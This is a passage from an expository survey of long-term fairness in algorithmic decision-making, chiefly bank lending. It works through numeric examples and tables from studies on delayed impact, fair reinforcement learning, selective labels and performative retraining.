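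The position of demographic parity on this curve depends on the other group. Suppose 80% of group B have a score of 700 and the rest have 500. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Beyond 40%, each extra loan in group A loses 1.5 on average and each extra loan in group B earns 0.5, so a higher rate increases profit only if group B is more than three times as large as group A.

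| Size of group B | Approval rate under parity | Change in group A's average |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of group A | 20% | +10.5 |
| Between half and three times group A | 40% | +14.25 |
| More than three times group A | 80% | −0.75 |

The same rule applied to the same applicants can therefore do nothing for group A, help it as much as possible, or harm it. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough minority and approving its applicants at the rate most profitable for the other group would lower its average score.

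Equality of opportunity is sometimes safer than parity. If group B is four times as large as group A, parity lowers group A's average by 0.75 points, while under equality of opportunity the bank approves only 40% of group A and the average rises by 14.25 points. But if group B is five times as large, equality of opportunity raises group A's approval rate to about 85% and lowers its average by 2.5 points, which is worse than under parity. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule for which criterion gives better outcomes.

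Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 of group A's 100 applicants have a score of 700 and the other 70 have a score of 400, at which only 5% repay. In group B, half have 700 and half have 625. A bank that wants only profit approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B. These loans reach 89% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 55% of those in group B. If group B is four times as large, the bank can equalise these shares at the lowest cost by cutting group A's loans from 30 to about 18.

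### What the credit scores showed

Liu and colleagues applied the model to their credit-score sample, with the population set at 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity raised it about as much as lending for profit did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered the average. The bank then breaks even only on borrowers with a 91% chance of repaying, so the middle zone is wider, and the bank has more reason to keep the approval rate shared by both groups low.

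These results assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to make the bank a profit than to raise the borrower's score on average. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, this means that a default costs the bank more than twice what a repaid loan earns. Under this assumption, a bank that wants only profit never lowers a group's average score. Without it, the bank makes profitable loans that harm borrowers even when there is no fairness rule.

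If errors in the scores lead a bank to underestimate how likely group A is to repay, it lends too little to the group under any of the policies, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the rule and maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group A and give up half its profit from the group. This requires knowing the outcome curve, but so does judging whether parity helps.

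### More than one round

In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) used simulation to extend the lending model to many rounds. Each agent set its cutoffs using the loans it had already made. As in the earlier two-year example, equal rates in each round didn't produce equal rates over the whole run, and Srinivasan concludes that equality of opportunity is hard to interpret while the population is changing. Testing a new policy on old loan records doesn't help, because the records can't show how the policy will change later applicants.

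*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies how lending decisions affect people's qualifications in the long run. In its model, each person is either qualified or not, and a bank sees only a score that partly indicates which. In each round, the bank maximises its immediate profit, with or without a fairness constraint. Its decision to approve or refuse a person then affects whether that person is qualified in the next round. Approval may give people resources or encouragement (the "leg-up" effect), or it may reduce their incentive to make an effort (the "lack of motivation" effect).

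A simplified version shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the bank approves a fixed share of a group, whether or not people are qualified. Let g₀ be the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified by the next round, and g₁ the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, both averaged over approvals and refusals. The qualified share α stops changing when

α = (1 − α)g₀ + αg₁

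| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming qualified after approval | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of becoming qualified after refusal | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of staying qualified after approval | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of staying qualified after refusal | 70% | 90% |
| Long-run qualified share if the bank approves 30% | 52% | 68% |
| Long-run qualified share if the bank approves 60% | 64% | 56% |

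Doubling the approval rate raises the qualified share by 12 percentage points in one case and lowers it by 12 in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for two groups whose scores are equally informative but who respond differently to decisions. If the process has a single equilibrium, demographic parity and equality of opportunity both narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged when lack of motivation dominates, but the disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases.

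The constraints can even create a gap between two groups that would end up equally qualified under a bank that seeks only profit. Either constraint does this if the groups' scores reflect qualification differently. When groups respond to decisions in the same way and differ only in their scores, the results are mixed. In one such case, if the leg-up effect is strong enough and loans are profitable enough, equality of opportunity always narrows the gap, while parity either narrows or reverses it.

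Zhang and colleagues simulated the leg-up case with credit-score data and found that parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity. Liu and colleagues had found parity to be the harmful rule using the same kind of data. The results differ largely because of what the models assume about people who are unlikely to repay. In Liu's model, a loan usually lowers their scores, while in Zhang's leg-up case it improves their prospects.

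Some systems never reach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues also used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and treated incarceration as the decision. They tried 125 combinations of responses for each kind of effect. Where incarceration made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of cases under the policy without a fairness constraint. A high rate led to more incarceration, which lowered the rate and then reduced incarceration. The gap between groups in such a system has no long-run value, so the result depends on when it is measured.

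Changing the approval rate can't always make groups' qualified shares equal. In the leg-up example, the long-run qualified share is 40% if the bank refuses everyone and 80% if it approves everyone. If another group's share can only vary between 11% and 33%, no lending policy will make the two shares equal. Zhang and colleagues recommend also supporting people after a decision, since raising any of the four chances in the table always raises the long-run qualified share.

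### When patience makes fairness cheap

The people in the middle zone are the investment candidates in Jabbari and Wang's work. Jabbari and Wang proved that the price of fairness, the share of profit lost to the rule, can be near 100% in one round but low over many. Limiting the gap between the groups' average scores can be this expensive in one round even when the groups are almost identical. In one example, 99% of each group have a score of 400, and loans would hurt both them and the bank. The other 1% of group A have a score of 700 and always repay. The other 1% of group B have a score of 699 and repay two thirds of the time, so loans leave their average score unchanged. Lending to everyone in group A with a score of 700 would raise the group's average by 0.75 points. If the permitted gap is 0.1 points, the bank can make only 12% of those loans and loses 88% of its profit.

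The example also shows the limits of the single-round theorem. It needs a steep change in repayment between two nearly equal scores, and a permitted gap tiny even compared with the small difference between the groups. If the bank could leave a gap of one point, fairness would not reduce its profit. The theorem for nearly identical groups also excludes loans that are bad for both sides. Otherwise, the bank could narrow the gap by lending to people in group A who would probably default, which would lower the group's average.

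Jabbari and Wang analyse a simple investment policy over many rounds. The bank lends to everyone whose score would rise on average if they received a loan, and keeps lending to those who have always repaid. Nearly all of these borrowers eventually reach the maximum score, where they always repay, so the early losses become negligible compared with later profits. They prove that, with 99% probability, the gap shrinks by at least β/2, where β is a lower bound on the part of group A's advantage that comes from people worth lending to. The price of fairness falls to roughly the initial chance of default.

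The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Each success cuts the chance of failure by at least two thirds.
- Everyone whose score a loan would raise on average is already very unlikely to default. The limit is β divided by a large constant times the maximum score.
- The permitted gap is larger than β, plus an allowance for people whom the bank never lends to.

With a maximum score of 100, a β of 10 and a constant of 10, the highest allowed chance of default is 1%. But a borrower with a 1% chance of default is an investment candidate only if a default costs the bank more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, every investment candidate has at least a 20% chance of default. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the borrowers who most need a patient bank. It also allows a larger gap than the single-round theorem, where the high price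 appears only as the permitted gap approaches zero.

A second theorem drops the limit on defaults and shows that the price of fairness falls to zero in the long run. It assumes that every possible loan raises the borrower's score on average, so nobody is in the harmful zone. It also assumes that the bank makes many loans to each person before updating the score, so that luck averages out. With score changes of 75 and 150 points and 100 rounds, the formula requires more than 5,000 loans per person in each round.

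Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy earned more and left a smaller gap than a bank that maximised immediate profit or either of two banks that limited the gap in each round. This held even though the simulated repayment chances broke the assumption about how quickly failure declines. However, the settings printed in the paper's appendix also break the assumption that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. A default loses the bank only as much as a repaid loan earns, but it lowers the borrower's score by seven times as much as repayment raises it. The bank therefore profits from loans that lower scores on average whenever the chance of repayment is between 50% and 87.5%, which includes nearly everyone in the disadvantaged group. If the simulation used these settings, the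 investment policy may have done better because the other banks made harmful loans.

The basic mechanism doesn't need these assumptions. In the earlier example, a loan to someone with a score of 625 paid for itself in two rounds. But the theorems don't show how many real borrowers are like that, or how long a bank would have to wait.

### When a fairer policy also suits the lender

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a bank that chooses a policy from past data gives fairness too little weight. The bank minimises

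(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. On past data, a higher λ always looks at least as costly for the bank. Valdrighi and colleagues then let each policy change people's scores, apply it again to the population it has created, and compare the results. A policy is "dominated" if a fairer one does at least as well for both the bank and fairness in this second round, and better for at least one of them.

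They consider two kinds of fairness. The Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, lowers the refusal rate for whichever group the bank refuses more often. The egalitarian version closes the gap between the groups' refusal rates, which amounts to demographic parity. Only the egalitarian version can lead the bank to refuse more people in the advantaged group.

Suppose a bank with a break-even point of 80% lends to someone with a 79% chance of repaying. It expects to lose 0.05. If the borrower repays and the higher score means a 92% chance next time, the next loan earns 0.60 on average. If the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse them in future. A loss of 0.05 now therefore brings an expected 0.47 later. For someone exactly at break-even, the later gain is

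cost of a default × (chance of repayment after repaying once − break-even chance)

which is positive whenever repaying raises the score. This leads to the main theorem. Under Rawlsian fairness, if lending at the break-even point leaves people in the disadvantaged group cheaper for the bank to deal with than refusing them, there is a range of weights, starting at zero, that some higher weight dominates. The proof assumes that repayment becomes steadily more likely as scores rise, that the chance of repayment at each score stays fixed, and that a refusal never raises anyone's score.

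Under egalitarian fairness, the bank must also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing good borrowers in the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other. The first condition failed in the simulation with credit-score data, where 88% of people were white and 12% were Black. The cutoff for white applicants rose to about 700, and the bank did best with no weight on fairness. The optimistic result therefore doesn't extend to demographic parity, the rule that did harm in Liu's simulation.

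The Rawlsian results were better. Valdrighi and colleagues took 150 points off for a default and 50 for a refusal, and varied the reward for repaying:

| Points gained by repaying | Dominated weights | Cutoff for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | 550 |

A bank that ignored fairness would have used a cutoff of about 655 for Black applicants. The cutoff for white applicants did not change. The more borrowers gain by repaying, the more a bank loses by ignoring fairness.

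This comparison leaves out the bank's losses in the first round, which are negligible for borrowers just below the break-even point but not for those far below it. A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses 0.5 on average. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, the bank expects to make 0.175 in the second round. This counts as a gain in the comparison, although the bank expects to lose 0.325 over the two rounds. The dominated ranges therefore don't show that a bank would make more money overall by using the lower cutoffs.

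### Gains that come from failure

The bank can gain even when borrowers are worse off. If the bank loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying. A loan to one of these borrowers lowers their score by 37.5 points on average. The bank still gains in the second round, because it lends again only to the half who repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues find that a small increase in the weight on fairness avoids this harm to borrowers if the bank's break-even point is above the borrower's. The same condition protects borrowers in Liu's model.

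The problem is worse if the bank measures its loss by accuracy, so that refusing someone who would have repaid also counts as an error. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which stays the same after a repayment but falls to 10% after a default. If the bank refuses such applicants both times, its second decision is wrong half the time. If it lends to them the first time, half default, and refusing those defaulters the second time is wrong only 10% of the time. Refusing everyone the second time is then wrong 30% of the time on average, instead of 50%, because half the borrowers have defaulted and are less likely to repay.

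Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this extreme case, in which scores could only fall. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay, but the bank's accuracy improved, so small weights still counted as dominated. When they measured the bank's loss by profit instead of accuracy, increasing the weight never improved the bank's results.

A fairness measure can hide harm in the same way. Equality of opportunity counts a refused loan only if the applicant would have repaid it. If being refused damages people's finances more than defaulting would, a bank can improve its score by refusing applicants until they would no longer repay, because the measure then stops counting their refusals.

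### The assumptions that decide the sign

Someone with a score of 500 and a 50% chance of repaying is a useful test, because demographic parity can require the bank to lend to such people. The models disagree about whether a loan would help:

| Assumption | Effect of a loan compared with a refusal |
|---|---|
| A refusal leaves the score unchanged (Liu and colleagues) | 37.5 points worse |
| A refusal costs 50 points (Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations) | 12.5 points better |
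| Approval gives people a leg-up (Zhang and colleagues) | More likely to be qualified next time |
| Approval reduces motivation (Zhang and colleagues) | Less likely to be qualified next time |

Counting the harm of being refused a loan can change which policy is better for a group. In the first example, parity at an 80% approval rate lowered group A's average by 0.75 points, while lending for profit raised it by 10.5. If each refusal also takes away 50 points, the average falls by 10.75 under parity and by 29.5 under lending for profit. Liu and colleagues left this harm out because a refused application affects a credit score much less than a default does. That is reasonable for the score itself, but people who can't get a loan may also turn to more expensive lenders or, as in the Eutopia simulator, stop applying.

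Whether a rule helps a group also depends on how well-being is measured. When parity lowered group A's average score, it also raised the group's loans from 20 to 80. Someone who judges the rule by later scores would reject it, but someone who values access to credit for its own sake could accept a small fall in scores.

None of these papers measured how loans and refusals change people's lives. The credit-score data describe a population at one time, and the researchers assumed how lending would change it. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, try to estimate delayed effects from data instead. Their classification algorithm, ELF, lets the user limit the probability of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. With enough data and under mild assumptions, it finds a fair model if one exists. Gohar and colleagues explain that such methods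 use importance sampling, which reweights the recorded results of past decisions to estimate what a new policy would do. This works only for decisions that have sometimes been made. If a bank has never lent to anyone with a score of 500, it can't tell from its records whether such loans help, and it can find out only by making some.

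## Who bears the cost while the agent learns

A bank can lend to people with a credit score of 500 to learn whether they repay, but those who default end up with damaged credit. If it lends only to people whose chances of repaying it already knows, it may keep refusing others who would have repaid. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that anything an algorithm does in its first round might be unfair if it knows nothing about its environment and has no policy already known to be fair.

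If an agent must give all actions equal chances until it has enough data to tell them apart, learning can take exponentially long, so the methods below constrain group averages instead. They differ in what the bank must know in advance and in who bears the consequences of what it doesn't know.

### Selective labels

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its decisions determine which outcomes (labels) enter its data, a problem known as selective labels.

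Selective labels can make a mistake permanent. Suppose 90% of a group would repay, the bank needs an 80% repayment rate to break even, and it makes ten trial loans. There is a 7% chance that three or more borrowers default. The bank then estimates the repayment rate at 70% or less and stops lending to the group, so it gets no more data to correct the estimate. With 100 trial loans, the chance of wrongly giving up on the group is below 0.1%, so small groups are most at risk. If the true rate is instead 70% but nine of the first ten borrowers repay, the bank keeps lending and soon sees enough defaults to correct its estimate.

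Selective labels prevent a bank from checking equality of opportunity in its own records, but it can still check demographic parity by counting approvals.

### Equal rates at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, consider a bank that plans ahead but must treat groups equally at every step. It learns over many episodes, which are separate runs of H steps, such as successive mortgage seasons. Each person has a visible score and a hidden qualification, and the two groups may respond differently to loans. The bank maximises its total expected reward over an episode, subject to

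Pr(approve at step h | group A) = Pr(approve at step h | group B)

for every step h. For equality of opportunity, the same equation applies to qualified people only. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It counts how often each state and decision led to each next state, and uses the counts to estimate transitions and rewards.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of combinations it has rarely seen, which encourages the bank to try them.
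3. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated gap between groups stays within a tolerance at every step. The tolerance shrinks as data accumulate.
4. In episode k, it approves people at every score with a probability of at least k^(−1/3).

The minimum approval rate keeps the bank learning how loans affect people it would otherwise refuse. The rate is 50% in episode 8 and still 10% in episode 1,000. In the earlier lending example, a loan lowered a credit score of 500 by 37.5 points on average, so the bank gets this information by making loans that tend to harm early applicants with poor prospects.

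After enough episodes, the gap between groups and the bank's lost reward are both, with high probability, at most proportional to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Cutting this limit to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes. Before the guarantee begins, the constraint's tolerance can be too loose to matter. With the ten states and eight steps of the paper's credit simulation, 95% confidence and 100,000 episodes, the formula gives a tolerance of at least 100 percentage points, which permits any gap, until the bank has seen every combination of state and decision about 255,000 times.

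In simulation, the algorithm reached a smaller gap between groups than a method that only penalised unfairness, at the same level of reward, even though the bank's rewards strongly favoured one group. But Deng, Sun and colleagues assume that the training data show whether each person was qualified, including people the bank refused, which removes the problem of selective labels. They also acknowledge that their constraint doesn't resolve the conflict Liu and colleagues found between a bank's reward and its borrowers' well-being.

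### No violation in any episode

Satija and colleagues allow approval rates to differ at individual steps but limit the gap over a whole episode. If J is the total benefit that a member of a group can expect, such as the number of loans, every policy the bank uses must satisfy

|J(group A) − J(group B)| ≤ ε

The bank doesn't know the transitions or rewards, and they may differ between groups. It does know each group's starting distribution of scores, and it has a starting policy whose gap is at most ε₀, which is smaller than ε. In lending, Satija and colleagues suggest approving everyone, which gives both groups the same number of loans. Before each episode, the algorithm takes these steps:

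1. It estimates the transitions and rewards, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
2. For each policy, it compares a high estimate of one group's benefit with a low estimate of the other's, and then does the reverse. It keeps the policy only if neither gap exceeds ε.
3. If even the starting policy has an estimated worst-case gap above (ε + ε₀)/2, the data are still too thin, and the bank uses the starting policy for another episode.
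4. Otherwise, the bank uses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of profit among those that remain.

Suppose a policy would give members of group A an estimated 3.0 loans each, give or take 0.4, and those of group B 3.3, give or take 0.2. The worst-case gap is 3.5 − 2.6 = 0.9, so the policy passes if ε is 1. If the uncertainty for group A were 0.6, the gap would be 1.1 and the bank couldn't use the policy. Having little data on one group therefore limits which policies the bank can use for both groups.

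With probability 1 − δ, no episode violates the constraint. The bank's total lost profit over K episodes has one part that grows with √K and another that doesn't depend on K. The second part is the profit lost while the bank uses the starting policy, and it is larger when ε₀ is close to ε.

With two groups, ten scores, ten steps per episode and a permitted gap of one loan, the formula keeps the bank on its starting policy until it has on the order of a billion observations of each score at each step. If the bank approves everyone in the meantime, it makes many harmful loans. In the earlier example, approving all of group A lowered the group's average score by 8.25 points. Refusing everyone would also satisfy the constraint, so the method protects early applicants from unequal treatment but not from a policy that is bad for both groups.

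In a small lending simulation, the algorithm reached good profits and almost never violated the constraint. A version that treated its estimates as exact lost very little profit while learning but often violated the constraint. Selective labels aren't an obstacle here, because the constraint counts loans and the bank knows whom it approved.

Satija and colleagues also tested neural-network versions, which have at best approximate guarantees. In one task, small and large simulated agents had to find their way through a maze, and the small ones could take a shortcut. The algorithms had no fair starting policy, so the gap between the groups was large at first. They then delayed the small agents' learning until the large ones could reach the goal consistently. Satija and colleagues warn that their approach can achieve fairness by making the better-off group worse off.

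### Letting later fairness offset earlier unfairness

Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, treat the whole population as the state. The bank observes the joint distribution of features, qualifications and group membership, and its action is a choice of cutoff for each group. At each step, D measures unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the gap in approval rates, for example, or in the share of people who are qualified. The expected fairness of an episode must reach a target c:

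E[(1 − D₁) + (1 − D₂) + … + (1 − D_H)] ≥ c

Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, puts an adjustable price ν on fairness:

1. It estimates two Q-values for each choice of cutoffs, one for reward and one for fairness, and adds a bonus for choices it knows little about.
2. It divides the possible cutoffs into regions and is more likely to choose a region with a high value of Q(reward) + νQ(fairness). It then picks cutoffs at random within that region.
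3. After each episode, it raises ν if estimated fairness fell short of the target and lowers it if there was a surplus, within fixed limits.

The theory assumes that transitions, rewards and fairness are all linear in d known features of the state and action. With high probability, the total lost reward and the total shortfall in fairness over K episodes are then both at most proportional to H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithms. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, faster than the k^(−1/3) of Deng, Sun and colleagues. (Wen and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, had proposed learning from a conservative policy first, with a total loss that grows as N^(2/3) over N episodes.)

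But the total shortfall is

max(0, Σ(c − fairness in episode k))

so a later surplus can cancel an earlier shortfall. If the target is 90, then 100 episodes at 80 followed by 100 episodes at 100 count as no shortfall at all, even though the later applicants may be different people. The limit also says little about the early episodes. No algorithm could have a total shortfall above HK, and ignoring constants, the limit is lower than that only when K is greater than H²d³. With monthly decisions, one-year episodes and five features, this takes 18,000 years.

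The measure of lost reward may also miss lasting damage, because it compares each episode's reward with what the best policy would earn from that episode's starting state. If earlier decisions have left fewer people qualified, the best policy also starts with fewer qualified people.

In one simulation, approving more people reduced the share who were qualified later. L-UCBFair learned to approve fewer qualified people at first, and qualification rates in both groups eventually became high. Yin and colleagues hoped to see this sacrifice of short-term reward, but part of the loss fell on the qualified people turned away early on. A second method, R-TD3, has no theoretical guarantee and delays fairness by design. Its weight on fairness at step τ of an H-step episode is τ/H, so the weight is only 10% when a tenth of the episode has passed.

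### Solving for a fair end state

All three methods need many rounds of feedback. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) object in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* that feedback can take years. Common datasets record reoffending after two years, students usually graduate three to six years after admission, and loans can run for 30 years. With frequent updates, two people with the same features may also get different decisions because one applied later.

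They propose estimating people's responses from past records and then calculating one policy that the bank never has to change. First, the bank estimates ℓ, the chance of repayment at each score, and g, the chance of each new score after each decision and outcome. With a policy π, the chance of moving from score x to score x′ is then

P(x → x′) = Σ g(x′ | x, d, y) π(d | x) ℓ(y | x)

summed over decisions d and outcomes y, separately for each group. Next, the bank chooses what it wants in the long run, such as the highest profit with an equality of opportunity gap of at most 0.01. Finally, it searches for a policy that leads to a stationary state with these properties. A stationary state is a distribution of scores μ that the policy leaves unchanged, so μ = μP. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and don't move between scores in a fixed cycle, the population converges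 to a single stationary state wherever it starts.

Suppose there are only two scores, low and high. In each round, 10% of people with a high score drop to a low one. Half of the low scorers who get a loan and repay it move up, and nobody else does. Among low scorers, 60% of group A and 80% of group B would repay. If u is a low scorer's chance of moving up, the long-run share with a high score is

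u/(u + 0.1)

If the bank lends to every low scorer in group A, u is 0.3 and the long-run share is 75%. Lending to three quarters of the low scorers in group B gives the same result.

If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have high scores at the start, the gap of 40 percentage points shrinks by 40% per round, to about 3 points after five rounds, or 15 years with three-year loans. Until then, members of group A are still more likely to have low scores. The bank also refuses a quarter of the low scorers in group B, even though they are more likely to repay than the people it lends to in group A.

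Rateike and colleagues suggest subsidies to help people during the transition. A one-off subsidy that changes people's scores doesn't affect the stationary state, because the population converges to it from any starting point. In their simulations, one-off changes brought two populations closer to fairness during the transition but moved a third population further away.

### When the estimates are wrong

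If only 40% of the low scorers in group A repay, the same policy leads to a long-run share of 67% instead of 75%. The population still converges, but with a permanent gap of 8 points.

Rateike and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors on a simulated history based on 5,278 records from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. Their target was an equality of opportunity gap of at most 0.01:

| How the policy-maker learned the dynamics | Long-run gap | Sum of gaps over 200 steps |
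|---|---|---|
| Knew them exactly | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| From past data only | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| During use only | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| From past data, then ten steps of updates during use | 0.010 | 5.1 |

A policy learned from past data alone produced a gap seven times the permitted level, although its utility was almost the same as with exact knowledge. Updating the policy during use reduced the gap almost to the permitted level, but it means the agent is again learning from the people affected, if on a smaller scale.

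Past records also have selective labels, meaning that they show outcomes only for people who were approved. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in a workshop version of the same paper, simulated 50,000 loan applicants and hid the repayment outcomes of those the bank refused. One set of records came from a bank that approved people at random, and another from a biased bank that approved 90% of higher-scoring white applicants but only 30% of higher-scoring Black applicants. The policy calculated from the random bank's records was slightly less fair than one based on the true probabilities. The policy from the biased bank's records was the least fair of the three, though its fairness gap was still small. It also gave Black applicants more loans than the other two policies did, possibly including loans to people who couldn't repay. A bank that had refused Black applicants too often could therefore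 overcorrect by lending to them too freely.

Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*, suggest that how a decision-maker handles uncertainty about the dynamics can affect fairness. After ten trial loans to a group, for example, a cautious bank might assume the lowest plausible repayment rate and stop lending, while a bank that explores might assume the highest and continue.

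### Learning in a simulator

An agent in a simulator can make mistakes without hurting anyone. It can also run millions of episodes, so it may achieve a guarantee that would take thousands of years in a real bank. Hu and colleagues trained their fair policies in simplified models of lending, attention allocation and epidemic control. InsightFair, the algorithm of Deng, Jiang and colleagues, uses its learned model as a simulator to compare plans.

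To train an agent in simulation, somebody has to specify how simulated people respond, which the bank doesn't know. In Rateike and colleagues' main lending simulation, a default leaves a borrower's score unchanged. In the transition tables of the 2023 version, 90% of defaulters instead move to the lowest of four score classes. Approving too many people seems harmless under the first assumption, because a loan can never lower anyone's score, but it can do serious damage under the second. An agent can learn a policy that is fair in either simulator, but the bank still won't know which simulator better reflects how its customers respond.

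The evidence for all four methods for unknown dynamics is limited because their designers tested them only in simulations. Yin and colleagues write that truly validating such an approach requires deploying it on real people, which may be "practically and ethically fraught".

Checking the simulator against past records wouldn't be enough, because they leave out the loans the bank never made. A stronger test would be to fix the simulator in advance and use it to predict how a new policy will change repayment, scores and applications in each group. The bank could then introduce the policy in randomly chosen branches and compare the results with the predictions and with the other branches. It would also have to approve some applicants below its usual cutoff at random, and follow everyone, including those it refused, for the full term of the loans. If the predictions held for both groups, this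 would be good evidence that the policy stays fair outside the simulator, at least for similar customers and economic conditions.

The cost of such a test depends on whom the bank includes. The bank needs about 288 loans per group to estimate a repayment rate of about 75% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's net loss per group equals its earnings on 72 repaid loans, while the borrowers' scores rise by 18.75 points on average. For borrowers with a score of 500, half of whom would repay, the bank needs about 384 loans per group for the same precision, and about 192 of those borrowers would default.

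## When the population reacts to the policy or conditions drift

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a loan to a given person will have the same likely effects next year as it does now. Valdrighi and colleagues make this assumption in their work on selective labels and suggest retraining the model periodically if conditions change. Retraining is a sensible response to a change the model didn't cause, such as a recession, but it can make things worse if people are reacting to the model itself.

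### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, which companies retrain on data from the people who still use them. Someone whose accent the software keeps misunderstanding is likely to give up on it. The next version then has less data on that accent, makes more mistakes with it and drives away more of the people who speak it. In their model, each group changes in size as follows:

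users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 new people join each group every round, and the share of users who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000.

Retraining can turn a small chance difference between two groups into a large one. In one simulation, both groups started with 1,000 users and similarly high accuracy, and a single rule worked well for everyone. Chance fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and retraining favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, nearly all the data came from one group.

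A simpler example from Hashimoto and colleagues shows why. Half of a company's users want a setting of −1 and half want +1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and a share e^(−loss) of users with that loss stay each round. The company always chooses the average of what its current users want. With equal groups, the setting is 0, everyone's loss is 1, and 37% of each group stay. If the +1 group is instead 1% above its usual size and the other is 1% below, the setting moves to 0.01, a slightly larger share of the +1 group stays, and in the next round the groups are about 1.1% away from their usual sizes. Although the company started from a perfectly fair setting and never used group membership, the imbalance keeps growing, by about 10% per round at first, until the setting suits only one group. At a setting of +1, just 2% of those who want −1 stay each round.

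Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to minimise the worst average loss over all populations within a certain distance of the observed one. This gives extra weight to users with high losses, whatever their group, so the company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, though it must guess the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. For a group that makes up a share α of users, the distance is (1/α − 1)², which is 1 for half the users and 361 for 5%. In a test with an autocomplete system, the method made minority users more satisfied on average. But because it gives weight to anyone with a high loss, it protects a small group efficiently only if losses differ more between groups than within them.

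The fairness rule that keeps both groups in the system depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that equalising the groups' losses preserves their shares of the population if people leave because of those losses. Other rules, such as equal approval rates, can let one group shrink.

### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the MDP to cover such reactions. In a performative MDP, the reward function and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy π, so each policy has its own environment. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), its value after people have reacted to it. It is performatively stable if no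 other policy would do better in the environment it has produced:

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every policy π′

The two can differ even with one state, as Mandal and colleagues show with an example that fits lending. Suppose a bank divides its loans between first-time and returning borrowers. The more it lends to newcomers, the riskier the newcomers it reaches, but the better its supply of returning borrowers:

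| Share of loans to first-time borrowers | A first-time loan earns | A returning loan earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 25% policy is optimal. But a bank that retrains on its results sees that returning borrowers earn it more, so it starts lending only to them and shuts out every newcomer. Its average earnings then fall to 0.50. Both kinds of loan now earn the same, so the bank has no reason to switch back, and the new policy is stable even though it earns less.

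Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the agent's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and an environment that changes by at most 1% as much as the agent's behaviour does, the guarantee requires a penalty weight above about 2 million. The total discounted reward is at most 10 if each reward is at most 1, so profit would have hardly any effect on a policy trained this way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may also converge with a much smaller penalty.

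*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the result to environments with a linear structure. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the stable policies found in this line of work are suboptimal, and aims for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy.

### Fairness tests when predictions change outcomes

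*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that stable solutions can be unfair, leaving one group with much higher losses than another. Common fairness corrections may fail in this setting and may also destroy stability, so the paper proposes corrections designed to preserve it.

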